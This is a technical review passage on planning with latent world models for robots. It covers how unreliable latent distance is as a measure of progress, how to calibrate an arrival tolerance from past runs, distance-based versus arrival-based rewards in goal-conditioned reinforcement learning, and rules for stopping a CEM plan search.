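Latent distance is most reliable close to the goal. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares latent distance to a goal with the length of the shortest path there, placing the dot at every position on a grid in TwoRoom. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, where 1 means full agreement, but −0.17 over the whole arena. In all four LeWorldModel tasks, the typical latent distance rose over a short range and then levelled off.

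*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), a follow-up study of TwoRoom, used a model retrained from scratch to measure how early this happens.

| True distance between two positions (units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

A tolerance of 20.3 would accept the average pair of positions more than 150 units apart and reject the average pair 80 to 100 units apart. A tolerance for recognizing arrival should therefore be well below 16, where latent distance still rises with true distance. The levelling off harms an arrival test less than it harms steering, because the test only has to separate scenes at the goal from all others. It is a bigger problem for an agent that has to estimate how far it still has to go, because a latent distance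 of about 20 can correspond to a true distance of 60 units or 300.

You et al. replace the straight-line distance with the length of a path through latents from the training recordings, so that each hop is short enough for latent distance to be reliable. This raised the success rate for the farthest TwoRoom goals from 27% to 95%. It makes little difference to judging arrival, because their method still uses the straight-line distance once the two latents are close neighbours.

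Even close to the goal, the same physical error produces different latent distances for different objects. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* on nine simulated tasks in which an arm handles an object. Moving only the hand by 5 cm changed the planner's latent score 2.6 to 14 times as much, depending on the task, as leaving only the object off target by its success threshold. Arms fill more of the image than small objects do, and latent distance depends on the whole image.

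If an object at its success threshold adds 1 to the latent distance, a hand 5 cm out of place adds 14 in the task with the largest ratio. If the evaluator checks only the object, an ε of 1 will reject many successful scenes because the hand is slightly out of place. An ε of 14 will accept those scenes, but it will also accept scenes where the hand is exactly right and the object is far beyond its threshold. No value in between removes both errors, and the best compromise is different in the task with a ratio of 2.6.

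The appearance of a scene also affects latent distance. For early tests, Singh built a simplified version of TwoRoom with a slightly different border and door, which looks almost the same to a person. Frames from the original were typically 2.43 from their nearest neighbour in latent space, whereas frames from the lookalike were 61.03 from the nearest original frame. If the goal image came from one version and the camera frames from the other, the dot could be exactly at its goal but far outside any tolerance fitted to the original. A real robot faces a similar problem if someone takes the goal photograph in the morning and the robot works in the evening.

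### Predicted and observed distances disagree

A plan's predicted residual distance can be very different from the distance observed after the agent carries it out. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied decisions from failed runs of LeWorldModel on the cube task. They reset the simulator to the moment of the decision and executed both the planner's chosen plan and an alternative that the search had considered. The distances below are squared, which does not affect the comparison as long as ε is squared too.

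| Decision and plan | Outcome | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision, chosen plan | Failure, cube 10.00 cm from goal | not reported | 207.37 |
| First decision, alternative | Success, cube 1.49 cm from goal | not reported | 345.24 |
| Second decision, chosen plan | Failure | 2.87 | 227.16 |
| Second decision, alternative | Success | 55.00 | 81.32 |

In the first decision, the encoder placed the failure closer to the goal than the success, so even perfect predictions would not have helped. Any ε large enough to accept the success would also have accepted the failure. In the second decision, the observed distances were in the right order, and any squared tolerance between 82 and 227 would have separated the two outcomes. But the planner had only the predicted distances, which were in the wrong order. A squared tolerance of 10 on the predictions would have accepted the failing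 plan and rejected the successful one.

No single tolerance on the observed distances accepts both successes and rejects both failures. A tolerance must be at least 345.24 to accept both successes, and it then accepts both failures as well.

Zeng and colleagues picked these cases as examples of failure, so the cases do not show how common the problem is. In a larger set of comparisons on the cube task, latent distance put physically different scenes in the wrong order 45.5% of the time. Their training method, which adds physical positions and several other terms to the loss, reduced this to 32.8%.

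Zhang and Li tested how much of the trouble comes from the predictor by executing the candidate plans from the last round of the search in 144 episodes per task. They used JEPA-WM, the model released by Terver and colleagues. In each episode, they measured how much worse the physical outcome was for the candidate with the smallest latent distance than for the best candidate. They divided the total of these losses by the total loss from picking candidates at random. A score of 0 means choosing by latent distance always finds the best candidate, and a score of 1 means it does no better than chance.

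| Task | Using predicted distance | Using observed distance |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze (a ball in a maze) | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Wall (a dot moving between two rooms) | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| PushT | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reach-wall (an arm reaching around a wall) | 0.94 | 0.83 |

In PointMaze, nearly all of the loss comes from prediction errors, so measuring the observed distance after the movement would help a lot. In PushT it would help very little, because even the distance between the true final scene and the goal predicts success poorly. These scores measure only how well latent distance ranks plans within an episode. Even a score of 0 would not guarantee that the same ε works in every episode, since all the distances in one episode could be twice as large as in another.

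The predicted distance of the plan the search selects also tends to be too low. The search compares thousands of plans and keeps those with the smallest predicted distances, which favours plans whose distances are underestimated. The failing plan, for example, had a predicted distance of 2.87 and an observed distance of 227.16. An engineer who uses both predicted and observed distances needs a separate tolerance for each, set from data of that kind.

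### Setting ε from past runs

Suppose an engineer has 19 successful runs on one task, as judged by the evaluator, and writes down the observed latent distance at the end of each. In this invented example, the sorted distances are:

2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.4, 3.7, 3.9, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 5.0, 5.3, 5.7, 6.1, 6.8, 8.0, 11.5

The engineer takes the 18th smallest value and sets ε to 8.0. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as these 19, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 8.0 only if it is one of the two largest, so the expected rate of missed arrivals is 2 in 20, or 10%.

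More generally, for $n$ successful runs and an acceptable rate of missed arrivals $\alpha$, the engineer takes the $k$-th smallest distance, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this gives $k = 18$. A 5% rate would require using the largest of the 19 distances, and a 1% rate would require at least 99 successful runs. The argument holds for a distribution of any shape. Conformal methods use the same counting to set thresholds for declining.

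The 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineer might have collected, so the true rate for any particular set can be higher or lower. It has about an 8% chance of being above 20%, which happens if at least 18 of the 19 distances fall in the lowest 80% of the distribution. Collecting more runs reduces this risk.

The engineer also has to decide when to measure the distance. A benchmark simulator ends the run as soon as the criterion holds, so the 19 distances come from scenes that only just pass. If the robot would normally continue and settle closer to the goal, a smaller ε would be enough to detect most arrivals. It is better to collect the distances when the agent will apply the test, for example after each complete plan.

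The engineer can't judge the risk of false stops from the 19 successful runs, because they include no failures. A scene with the cube 10 cm from its goal might have a latent distance of 30 or of 3. To find out, the engineer needs failed runs and the smallest latent distance at any check in each one. The agent stops the first time the distance comes within ε, so a single low value can cause a false stop. Runs that eventually succeed can also contain false stops, if the distance falls below ε before the object is in place.

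Suppose that 5 out of 20 failed runs came within 8.0 at some point. The estimated rate of false stops among failed runs is then 25%. If only 2 came within 5.0, lowering ε to 5.0 would cut this rate to 10%. But 6 of the 19 successful runs ended above 5.0, so the agent would miss about a third of its arrivals. Which ε is better depends on how much harm each error does. If an arm opens its gripper when it stops, a false stop may make it drop a cup, while a missed arrival may only waste a few seconds, provided the arm does not push the cup away again.

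How far the engineer can trust a stop also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose ε is 8.0 and the agent meets the criterion in 30 out of 100 runs, roughly LeWorldModel's rate in stack. It stops correctly in 27 of these runs and falsely in 17 or 18 of the 70 failures, so about 39% of its stops are false. If it meets the criterion in 90 out of 100 runs, as in PushT, the same ε and error rates give 81 correct stops and 2 or 3 false ones, so only 3% of its stops are false.

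If failed runs are not available, the engineer can adapt the check that Hara and Suzuki applied to their physical criteria, counting how many scenes from unrelated recordings fall within the latent tolerance ε of the goal embedding. This will expose an ε that is much too loose, but unrelated scenes are easier to reject than near misses, so a low count does not show that false stops are rare.

Combining runs from different scenes can hide errors. Suppose 10% of an agent's successful runs take place in a dim room where latent distances are larger, and all of these runs end above ε. The overall rate of missed arrivals could then be the intended 10%, even though the agent would miss every arrival in the dim room. The engineer can set a separate ε for each type of scene, but this requires successful and failed runs from each type.

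Another option is to measure latent distance relative to a local scale. Sakib and colleagues decide which recorded frames are close enough to link in a graph by using the median squared distance covered by one recorded five-step block of actions. You and colleagues treat two latents as neighbours if the distance between them is no greater than the distance from either one to its 15th-nearest recorded latent. Both teams use these limits to build or measure routes, and neither tested them as a rule for stopping. But an ε of "half the distance of a typical action block" would adjust if a new encoder tripled every distance, and a limit based on nearby recordings would also vary from goal to goal. Neither would correct a case like the first cube decision, where the failed scene was closer to the goal embedding than the successful one.

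## Rewarding closeness or rewarding arrival during training

A policy that turns images directly into actions has no search step where engineers could apply a tolerance. When they train such a policy by reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives a number called the reward after each one, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to increase the total. The engineers therefore choose between minimizing and satisficing when they write the reward formula, before anyone gives the robot a goal image.

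Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common rewards for reaching a goal. One is the negative distance to the goal, and the other is a fixed payment for achieving it. If a tolerance decides what counts as achieving it, the two are

$$r_{\text{distance}} = -d, \qquad r_{\text{arrival}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \le \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

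where $d$ is the distance to the goal after the action. Researchers call the distance reward dense, because it gives feedback at every step, and the arrival reward sparse. In many of the experiments below, a simulator supplied the physical distance, so the reward used the evaluator's own threshold instead of a latent tolerance.

### What each reward pays for

Suppose a policy acts for six steps and the tolerance is 1. In the first two rows of the table, it starts 4 away from a goal behind a wall. In the last two, it starts 7 away from a goal and can never get closer than 4.

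| Behaviour | Distance after each step | Total distance reward | Total arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers in front of the wall | 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | −13 | 0 |
| Takes a detour around the wall | 5, 6, 5, 3, 1, 0 | −20 | 2 |
| Presses toward the unreachable goal | 6, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 | −27 | 0 |
| Stays where it is | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | −42 | 0 |

Under the distance reward, hovering has a higher total than the detour to the goal in the shorter episode. Over ten steps, hovering would total −21 and the detour would still total −20, so the better choice depends on episode length. The arrival reward gives the detour the higher total at either length, but it gives a policy that gets within 2 of the goal without reaching it no more reward than one that never moves.

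For the unreachable goal, a policy trained on the distance reward learns to press against the obstacle, much as a minimizing planner executes its closest plan. The arrival reward is 0 whatever the policy does, so the policy learns nothing from it about that goal. Neither reward encourages the policy to decline the goal. For that, an engineer would have to add halting as an action with its own reward, or train a separate estimate of whether the goal is feasible.

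### Ending the episode on arrival

Many training set-ups end the episode once the policy is within the tolerance. If arriving earns a reward of 1, a two-step route and a five-step detour both total 1, so training doesn't favor the shorter route unless later rewards count for less. A common alternative is a reward of −1 for each step that ends outside the tolerance and 0 for arriving. In episodes of fixed length, this subtracts 1 from every reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. When arrival ends the episode, the total is −1 times the number of steps that end outside the tolerance, which gives −4 for the detour and −6 for hovering.

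If closeness earns a positive reward, such as a similarity score between 0 and 1, ending the episode on arrival can make it more rewarding to stay just outside the tolerance than to reach the goal. A policy that stays at a similarity of 0.9 for six steps collects 5.4, while one that arrives on the second step collects at most 2.

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three rewards on a simulated two-joint arm that had to move its fingertip into a target. The first reward was the negative distance to the target when the fingertip was outside it and 1 when it was inside. The second was 0 outside and 1 inside. Both used episodes of 1,000 steps. The third was −1 per step, and the episode ended when the fingertip was in the target and almost at rest.

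Policies learned fastest with the distance reward, but after training, those trained with the −1 reward reached the target about three times as fast in the easier version of the task and twice as fast in the harder one. They also stayed in the target longer, even though their training episodes ended on arrival. This is probably because they had to be almost at rest to count as having arrived. A policy that only had to touch the target could have passed through it at full speed.

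### Learning from missed goals

A policy that never reaches the goal learns nothing from a reward given only on arrival. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates this with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained policy will almost never receive any other reward.

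Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) learns from failures by changing the goal afterwards, a technique called hindsight relabeling. If a robot tries to push a box to a target but leaves it 20 cm too far left, HER treats the place where the box ended up as the goal.

1. The system stores every step of the attempt with the original goal and a reward of −1.
2. It stores the same steps again, with the place where the box ended up as the goal.
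3. It recalculates the rewards for this second copy, in which the last step now counts as an arrival.
4. The learning algorithm trains on steps from both copies.

This works because the goal affects which actions the policy chooses but not what those actions do to the box. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for a different purpose. The policy also has to take the goal as an input, so that practice with one goal can help with another. Octo's training on Droid similarly treated later frames of a recording as goals.

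A standard algorithm solved the bit problem for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it. On a simulated robot arm that had to push, slide or lift an object, another standard algorithm failed at all three tasks without HER and solved them almost perfectly with it. The best version of HER relabeled each step with four or eight states from later in the same episode.

### The early comparisons

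Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained the arm with rewards based on either the remaining distance or the reduction in distance at each step. The arm learned none of the three tasks with either reward, with or without HER. They suggest that a policy can improve its total distance reward without meeting the success criterion at the end. A distance reward also penalizes clumsy pushes in the wrong direction, and some policies learned not to touch the box at all.

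*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on more tasks, including some with a 24-joint robot hand. HER with arrival rewards again did best, but HER could also learn from distance rewards, which had failed completely a year earlier. Without HER, distance rewards were usually easier to learn from than arrival rewards.

Plappert and colleagues offer two explanations for that advantage. First, the critic, a network that predicts future rewards, only has to separate success from failure, which is simpler than predicting exact distances and rotations. Second, a distance reward pushes the policy toward the most direct strategy, even when it would be better to grip an object firmly before turning it.

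A distance reward can also trap a policy behind an obstacle. In a maze from *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), an agent trained on distance learned to follow a corridor at the top and never reached the goal in five runs. An agent trained with HER reached it in one of five. HER's relabeling can teach a policy to return to places it has visited, but this doesn't help much if the policy has never been near the goal.

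Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start and treats the end point of each as a place for the other to avoid. An attempt that misses the goal scores its distance from the other's end point minus its distance from the goal, capped at 0. Two attempts that end at the same spot, 3 from the goal, each score −3. If one instead ends 4 from the goal and 5 from the other, it scores 0 despite being farther from the goal. Training usually leaves out the closer attempt unless it succeeded, which keeps the policy from settling at a dead end. The agent learned to reach the goal with this method in all five runs.

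### False rewards and missing rewards

When no sensor measures the physical state, an engineer has to calculate the arrival reward from images, and it will sometimes be wrong. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, asked whether false positive or false negative rewards do more damage. False positives reward scenes that fail the true criterion, and false negatives withhold the reward from scenes that meet it. They are the training equivalents of false stops and missed arrivals.

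Lin and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach a position and corrupted its rewards. In some runs they turned a share of the negative rewards positive (false positives), and in others a share of the positive rewards negative (false negatives). The arm still learned with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose. They explain that a false positive encourages the policy to return to a scene that does not complete the task. A false negative does less harm as long as other successful scenes still earn a reward.

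Equal error rates can produce very different numbers of errors, however. If 20 out of 1,000 steps end at the goal, a false negative rate of 10% removes 2 rewards, while a false positive rate of 10% adds 98, almost five times the number of arrivals. The rarity of arrivals may therefore explain part of the asymmetry. The test was also mild in one respect, because random errors are spread over many scenes and arriving still earns the most reward on average. An encoder that confuses two particular scenes will lead to a reward for the wrong one every time, and a policy can learn to exploit this.

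Lin and colleagues therefore gave a positive reward only if the camera observation matched the goal observation exactly. If each observation corresponds to only one physical state, this rule produces no false positives. But new camera images will practically never meet a tolerance of zero, so all the positive rewards must come from relabeling. For 45% of the training steps, they replaced the goal with the next observation, which guarantees a match. For another 45% they used an observation from later in the episode, and for the remaining 10% they kept the original goal. These last two groups almost always produce negative rewards, some of which are false negatives.

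To remove some false negatives, they discarded steps with a negative reward if the critic predicted almost as much future reward as at the goal. In a 50-step task with their settings, an action that reaches the goal is worth 50 and any other action at most 48, so they set the cut-off at 49.

A policy trained this way may take a slightly longer route, because it heads for one exact scene instead of the nearest acceptable one. Lin and colleagues proved that the best policy for exact matching reaches an acceptable scene within $t + w$ steps, where $t$ is the fewest steps to any acceptable scene and $w$ is the most steps needed to get from one acceptable scene to another by the fastest route. The delay is therefore at most $w$ steps.

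In simulated reaching tasks and a task where an arm pushed a rope into shape, exact matching did nearly as well as a reward based on true positions. Three rewards based on learned latents failed on the rope task, where policies found scenes that scored well without reaching the goal. Each experiment used only two random seeds, so small differences between the methods mean little. In one reaching test that used positions instead of images as input, a policy rewarded for coming within 5 cm stopped improving at about that distance, while one trained on exact matches kept getting closer.

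### How tight a training tolerance should be

These results favour a tighter tolerance for a training reward than for a stopping rule. If a stopping rule is too tight, a robot fails to detect that it has arrived. A tight tolerance does less harm in training, because a policy that receives no reward just outside the tolerance can learn to go closer, and relabeling supplies successful examples at any tolerance.

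False positives can also become more common during training, because the policy learns to visit rewarded scenes more often, including those rewarded by mistake. An engineer therefore has to keep comparing the reward with the evaluator's criterion as the policy changes.

As with stopping, a tighter tolerance does not help if the encoder places a failed scene closer to the goal than a successful one. Exact matching also requires the hand to be where the goal image shows it, even if only the cup matters, and this can make the route longer. The finished policy still needs a separate, looser tolerance for stopping.

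Some learned rewards tend to produce false positives instead. *DiWA* (2025) trains robot policies inside a world model and rewards them with a classifier that estimates whether a latent shows a completed task. Averaged over eight skills, the classifier recognized 98% of successful frames, but 11% of the frames it accepted were unsuccessful. Its training set included only 15% of the unsuccessful frames from the recordings. If the test set was reduced in the same way, about 45% of the frames the classifier accepted in complete recordings would be false positives.

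### Methods in 2025 and 2026

Arrival is still a common training objective. In *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for learning from fixed recordings, the formal objective rewards only an exact match with the goal state, but the evaluator uses a looser criterion for each task and ends the episode on arrival. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of −1 for each step outside a tolerance around the goal, and still relabels goals in hindsight.

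The finding that distance rewards speed up learning without necessarily improving the final result also applies beyond robot arms. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches for turning a crystal to a target orientation. The agent learned more slowly with −1 per step and a bonus of 100 on arrival than with dense rewards, but eventually performed equally well.

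Arrival rewards still work poorly when the goal is distant. Diaz-Bone and colleagues have the agent practise on intermediate goals that it can sometimes reach and that seem to lead toward the final one. Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, instead adds rewards at selected states where a learned value estimate indicates progress. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that even in small grid worlds, success rates ranged from 26% to 67% between runs that differed only in random seed.

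HER is no longer the strongest method on many simulated tasks. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains two encoders so that a state and action are embedded close to states that followed them and far from states in other episodes. The policy then chooses actions that make this embedding close to the goal's. This still minimizes a latent distance, but the distance reflects whether the agent can reach the goal, so a goal just behind a wall can be far away. With deeper networks than usual, this method beat five others, two of which used HER, on 8 of 10 tasks.

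Plain latent distance has also returned as a reward for refining policies that already work. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes using the negative squared distance to the goal embedding as the reward inside a world model. It limits how far ahead the model predicts and keeps the policy close to its original behaviour, so that training exploits fewer of the model's errors. The early failures involved policies trained from scratch, and a policy that can already get around a wall is less likely to get trapped behind it.

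In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) reward a policy for visiting the same states as successful attempts. They prove that this dense reward leaves the best policy for the arrival reward unchanged. In simulated and physical manipulation tasks, it improved existing policies significantly faster than the arrival reward alone.

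## When to stop searching for a better plan

Each further round of CEM usually lowers the predicted distance of the plans it finds, but the extra computing time is worthwhile only if the executed action also improves. Sometimes the action improves, sometimes it stays about as good, and on some tasks it gets worse.

In *When to Refine*, Huang (2026) varied the number of rounds in LeWorldModel's planner, with 32 trials for each setting. On PushT, the arm succeeded in 15 trials after 5 rounds, 30 after 15 rounds and 29 after 30 rounds. On Cube, it succeeded in 25 trials with either 5 or 30 rounds, although searching for 30 rounds took more than three times as long. Three Cube trials succeeded only with 5 rounds and three others only with 30, so the extra rounds changed the movements without improving them on average.

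In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the number of search rounds for each model and task until the success rate was very likely within 2 percentage points of the full search's rate. LeWorldModel's full search has 30 rounds, but 4 were enough on Cube, 9 on TwoRoom, 15 on PushT and 24 on Reacher. On new episodes, the shorter searches did as well as the full one or 3 points better. Under the same procedure, however, a faster variant of LeWorldModel lost 6 points on PushT.

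### Stopping when progress stalls

A fixed number of rounds gives easy and hard scenes the same computing time. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, instead end each search when it stops making progress. Let $e_n$ be the mean predicted distance (squared, in their case) of the best candidates in round $n$, which CEM keeps and which are called elites. This mean varies from round to round because CEM samples at random, so the rule smooths it and then measures the relative descent $q_n$:

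$$E_n = \tfrac{1}{2}e_n + \tfrac{1}{2}E_{n-1}, \qquad q_n = \frac{E_{n-1}-E_n}{E_{n-1}}$$

The search ends when $q_n$ stays below a threshold of 1% for two rounds in a row. This required number of rounds is called the rule's patience. The search runs for at least 3 rounds and at most 30.

In this invented example, the elites improve once and then stay the same:

| Round | Elite distance $e_n$ | Smoothed distance $E_n$ | Relative descent $q_n$ |
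|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 12 | 12.5 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 12 | 12.25 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 12 | 12.125 | 1.02% |
| 7 | 12 | 12.06 | 0.52% |
| 8 | 12 | 12.03 | 0.26% |

The search ends after round 8, six rounds after the last real improvement. Without smoothing, the relative descent would be zero in rounds 3 and 4, and the search would end after round 4. But an unsmoothed rule is more likely to stop because of an unlucky sample.

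If a new encoder tripled every distance, $q_n$ would stay the same, so the stall rule would not need a new setting, as a tolerance would. But the rule does not check whether a plan is near enough to the goal. For the blocked goal B in the earlier example, it would end the search once the distance settled near 38, and the arm would execute that plan. A planner with a stall rule is therefore still a minimizing planner, but its searches are shorter.

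Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on LeWorldModel's four tasks. The last column of the table shows a variant that tracks the single best candidate in each round instead of the elites' mean.

| Task | Best fixed number of rounds | Stall rule, elite mean | Stall rule, best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 90.0% at 30 rounds | 88.0% at 22.0 | 89.3% at 9.3 |
| PushT | 88.4% at 30 | 87.2% at 28.3 | 87.3% at 15.3 |
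| Reacher | 72.0% at 30 | 74.7% at 22.3 | 74.0% at 9.3 |
| Cube | 67.3% at 10 | 63.3% at 28.1 | 63.3% at 15.8 |

Differences of a few points mean little because the methods did not always run on the same episodes. On the first three tasks, the variant kept roughly the same success rate with a third to half of the rounds. On Cube, both rules kept searching past the depth with the highest success rate.

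The stall rule also worked in TD-MPC2, a planner that maximizes an estimate of future reward instead of minimizing the distance to a goal image. Across 19 simulated control tasks, the rule kept 98.9% of the best reward using an average of 3.8 rounds.

The predicted distance can keep falling after the arm's next movement has settled, or level off while the candidates still differ on that movement. Huang therefore trained a small classifier that either ends the search after five rounds or runs ten more. Its inputs are how much the predicted distance has fallen, how much the plan's first actions changed in the latest round, and how much those actions vary among the elites.

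On 32 new PushT trials, the planner that used the classifier succeeded in 25, compared with 28 for a planner that always ran 15 rounds and 17 for one that always ran 5. It scored 24% fewer plans than the 15-round planner. Choosing at random between 5 and 15 rounds would have produced about 23 successes for the same number of scored plans, so the classifier's advantage of about two successes could be due to chance. A short search can also create more work later. In Huang's results, the arm needed a second plan in 24 of the 32 trials after 5 rounds, compared with 10 after 15 rounds.

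### When success falls along with the distance

Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern on Wall, where DINO-WM has to move a dot through a door into another room. Success peaked at 57.6% after 11 rounds and dropped to 35.6% after 30, while the predicted distance kept falling. The stall rule ran for an average of 29 rounds and succeeded only 36.4% of the time.

The rule missed the peak because it counts any fall in predicted distance as progress. That distance was still improving by more than 1% in most rounds after the peak, so the search continued. Lowering the threshold to 0.3% made it stop even later. A higher threshold might have ended the search near round 11, but the distances alone don't identify that round as the right one.

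Zhang and colleagues prove that no stopping rule based only on predicted distance can succeed on every problem. Suppose the predicted distance falls identically on two problems, but the plan for the first works only from round 11 to round 19, and the plan for the second works only from round 20. The rule must stop both searches in the same round, so it fails on at least one. Zhang and colleagues constructed the two problems mathematically and did not find such a pair on Wall.

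Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, reproduced the decline. They executed DINO-WM's plan after every round, always from the same starting scene. Success was 56% after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. After round 11, the observed distance began to rise while the predicted distance fell.

The bias towards plans with underestimated distances grows as the search continues, because the good candidates become more alike and prediction errors account for more of the differences between them. Tian and colleagues measured this by executing 50 candidates from the same round. In round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted distance between two candidates also appeared in their observed distances. By round 20, the share had dropped to 44%.

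They traced the errors on Wall to a fault in the training data. The dot moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the dot's position, and CEM therefore selects actions that are too large. After the team corrected the positions and trained the model further, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%. Wall is therefore an extreme case. The fault is hard to notice because the model's prediction error on held-out recordings was normal and DINO-WM's published settings for Wall stop the search after 10 rounds, just before the decline.

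Milder versions occur elsewhere. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and search method, and counted how many of the problems solved in at least one round were not solved by the final plan. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of these problems. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. These figures overstate the harm because they include problems that a plan solved briefly by luck. On Cube with LeWorldModel, for example, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems solved in at least one round, but the overall success rate fell only from a peak of 68% to 64%.

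*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of a single decision by replaying the same first ten commands in 16 PushT cases and giving the next search 4, 8 or 12 updates. Every later search had 8 updates. The arm succeeded in 9 cases with 4 updates, 8 cases with 8 and 7 cases with 12. In the two cases where extra updates turned a success into a failure, they also lowered the chosen plan's predicted distance, from 19.7 to 10.3 in one and from 21.7 to 7.5 in the other. Extra updates can therefore lower the predicted distance and still make the outcome worse, but both cases come from the same scene, so they are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

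### A tree search that stops within the tolerance

A tolerance might do better than a stall rule on Wall. In all 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a successful early plan with the failed final one, the failed plan had the lower predicted distance. A planner that accepted the first plan within a suitable ε would have executed some of the successful plans before CEM replaced them. Choosing ε is difficult because if it is too large, the planner would also accept plans from the early rounds, before the search has found the door.

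The latent tree search by Gao and colleagues uses a tolerance of this kind. It works much like OMPL's RRT, including the fallback to the closest point found, but each point in the tree is a latent. To extend the tree, the planner picks one of these latents, samples an action, and uses DINO-WM to predict the next latent. It does this for many actions at once to save time. The search stops when a new latent is within ε of the goal embedding or the tree reaches its size limit.

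Gao and colleagues picked the latent to extend using either RRT's usual rule or KPIECE, which divides a simplified version of the latent space into a grid and favours cells that the tree has barely explored. Both methods can follow paths that first lead away from the goal, whereas CEM concentrates its samples around plans that already look good. Following such paths helps when a pusher has to go around a block before pushing it.

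The table shows how many of the 50 problems each planner solved and its median planning time on the problems it solved. The last column gives results for the tree search followed by a short CEM search that starts from the tree's plan.

| Task | CEM | RRT | KPIECE | KPIECE, then CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 50, 16.07 s | 49, 0.61 s | 48, 0.53 s | 49, 2.36 s |
| Wall | 44, 1.61 s | 39, 0.26 s | 42, 0.20 s | 45, 0.42 s |
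| PushT | 46, 13.33 s | 40, 0.72 s | 42, 0.97 s | 49, 3.39 s |
| Rope | 23, 28.69 s | 20, 1.66 s | 21, 1.51 s | 25, 2.08 s |

Without the extra CEM search, the trees were 6 to 30 times as fast as CEM but solved slightly fewer problems on every task. CEM could not match this speed just by searching less, as it solved only 21 problems on PushT with about an eighteenth of its usual budget. But the comparison changes both the search method and the stopping rule, so it doesn't show how much time the tolerance saved.

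The tolerance was also not enough on its own, because a latent could pass the test when the real scene did not meet the success criterion. The search could then end immediately with an empty plan. Gao and colleagues therefore required the planner to add a set number of latents to the tree before it could stop. Since the planner returns the closest latent in the tree, it now compares many plans before choosing one. It minimizes distance until it has added the required number of latents, and only then satisfices.

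Further minimization then improved the result. CEM can slightly adjust the actions in a plan, whereas a tree can return only the actions it sampled. On PushT, the short CEM search raised KPIECE's successes from 42 to 49 and RRT's from 40 to 47. Both planners improved on all four tasks, though sometimes by only one problem. They improved even on Wall, where long CEM searches can do harm, possibly because this search was short and started from a plan that already led through the door.

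On a physical arm that pushed a block, RRT followed by CEM solved 29 of 30 problems, and CEM alone solved 23. The difference was largest when the arm had to move around the block first, where the combination solved 9 of 10 problems and CEM alone solved 5. The combination was no longer faster, with a median planning time of 14.6 seconds compared with 12.5 for CEM alone.

### Why more search helps one task and harms another

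A plan can fail because the search never tried a good one, or because the search tried a bad one and the model scored it too well. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by using the planner's own distance formula to score a plan that is known to work. If that plan has a lower predicted distance than everything CEM tried, the search missed it, and a wider search may help. If CEM tried something with an equal or lower predicted distance, the problem is the scoring, and further minimization is unlikely to help.

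On PushT, the search caused 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures, and quadrupling the number of candidates raised its successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the scoring caused all 67 failures. The larger search lowered the predicted distance on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43.

When Jia and colleagues compared successful and failed plans for the same Metaworld task, the observed distance ranked 98% of the pairs correctly and the predicted distance only 25%, so the encoder was not the main problem. The type of failure also depends on the model. For PushT, they stored the predictor's weights with fewer bits, which makes its predictions less accurate, and left everything else unchanged. The share of DINO-WM's failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 91% at 4 bits.

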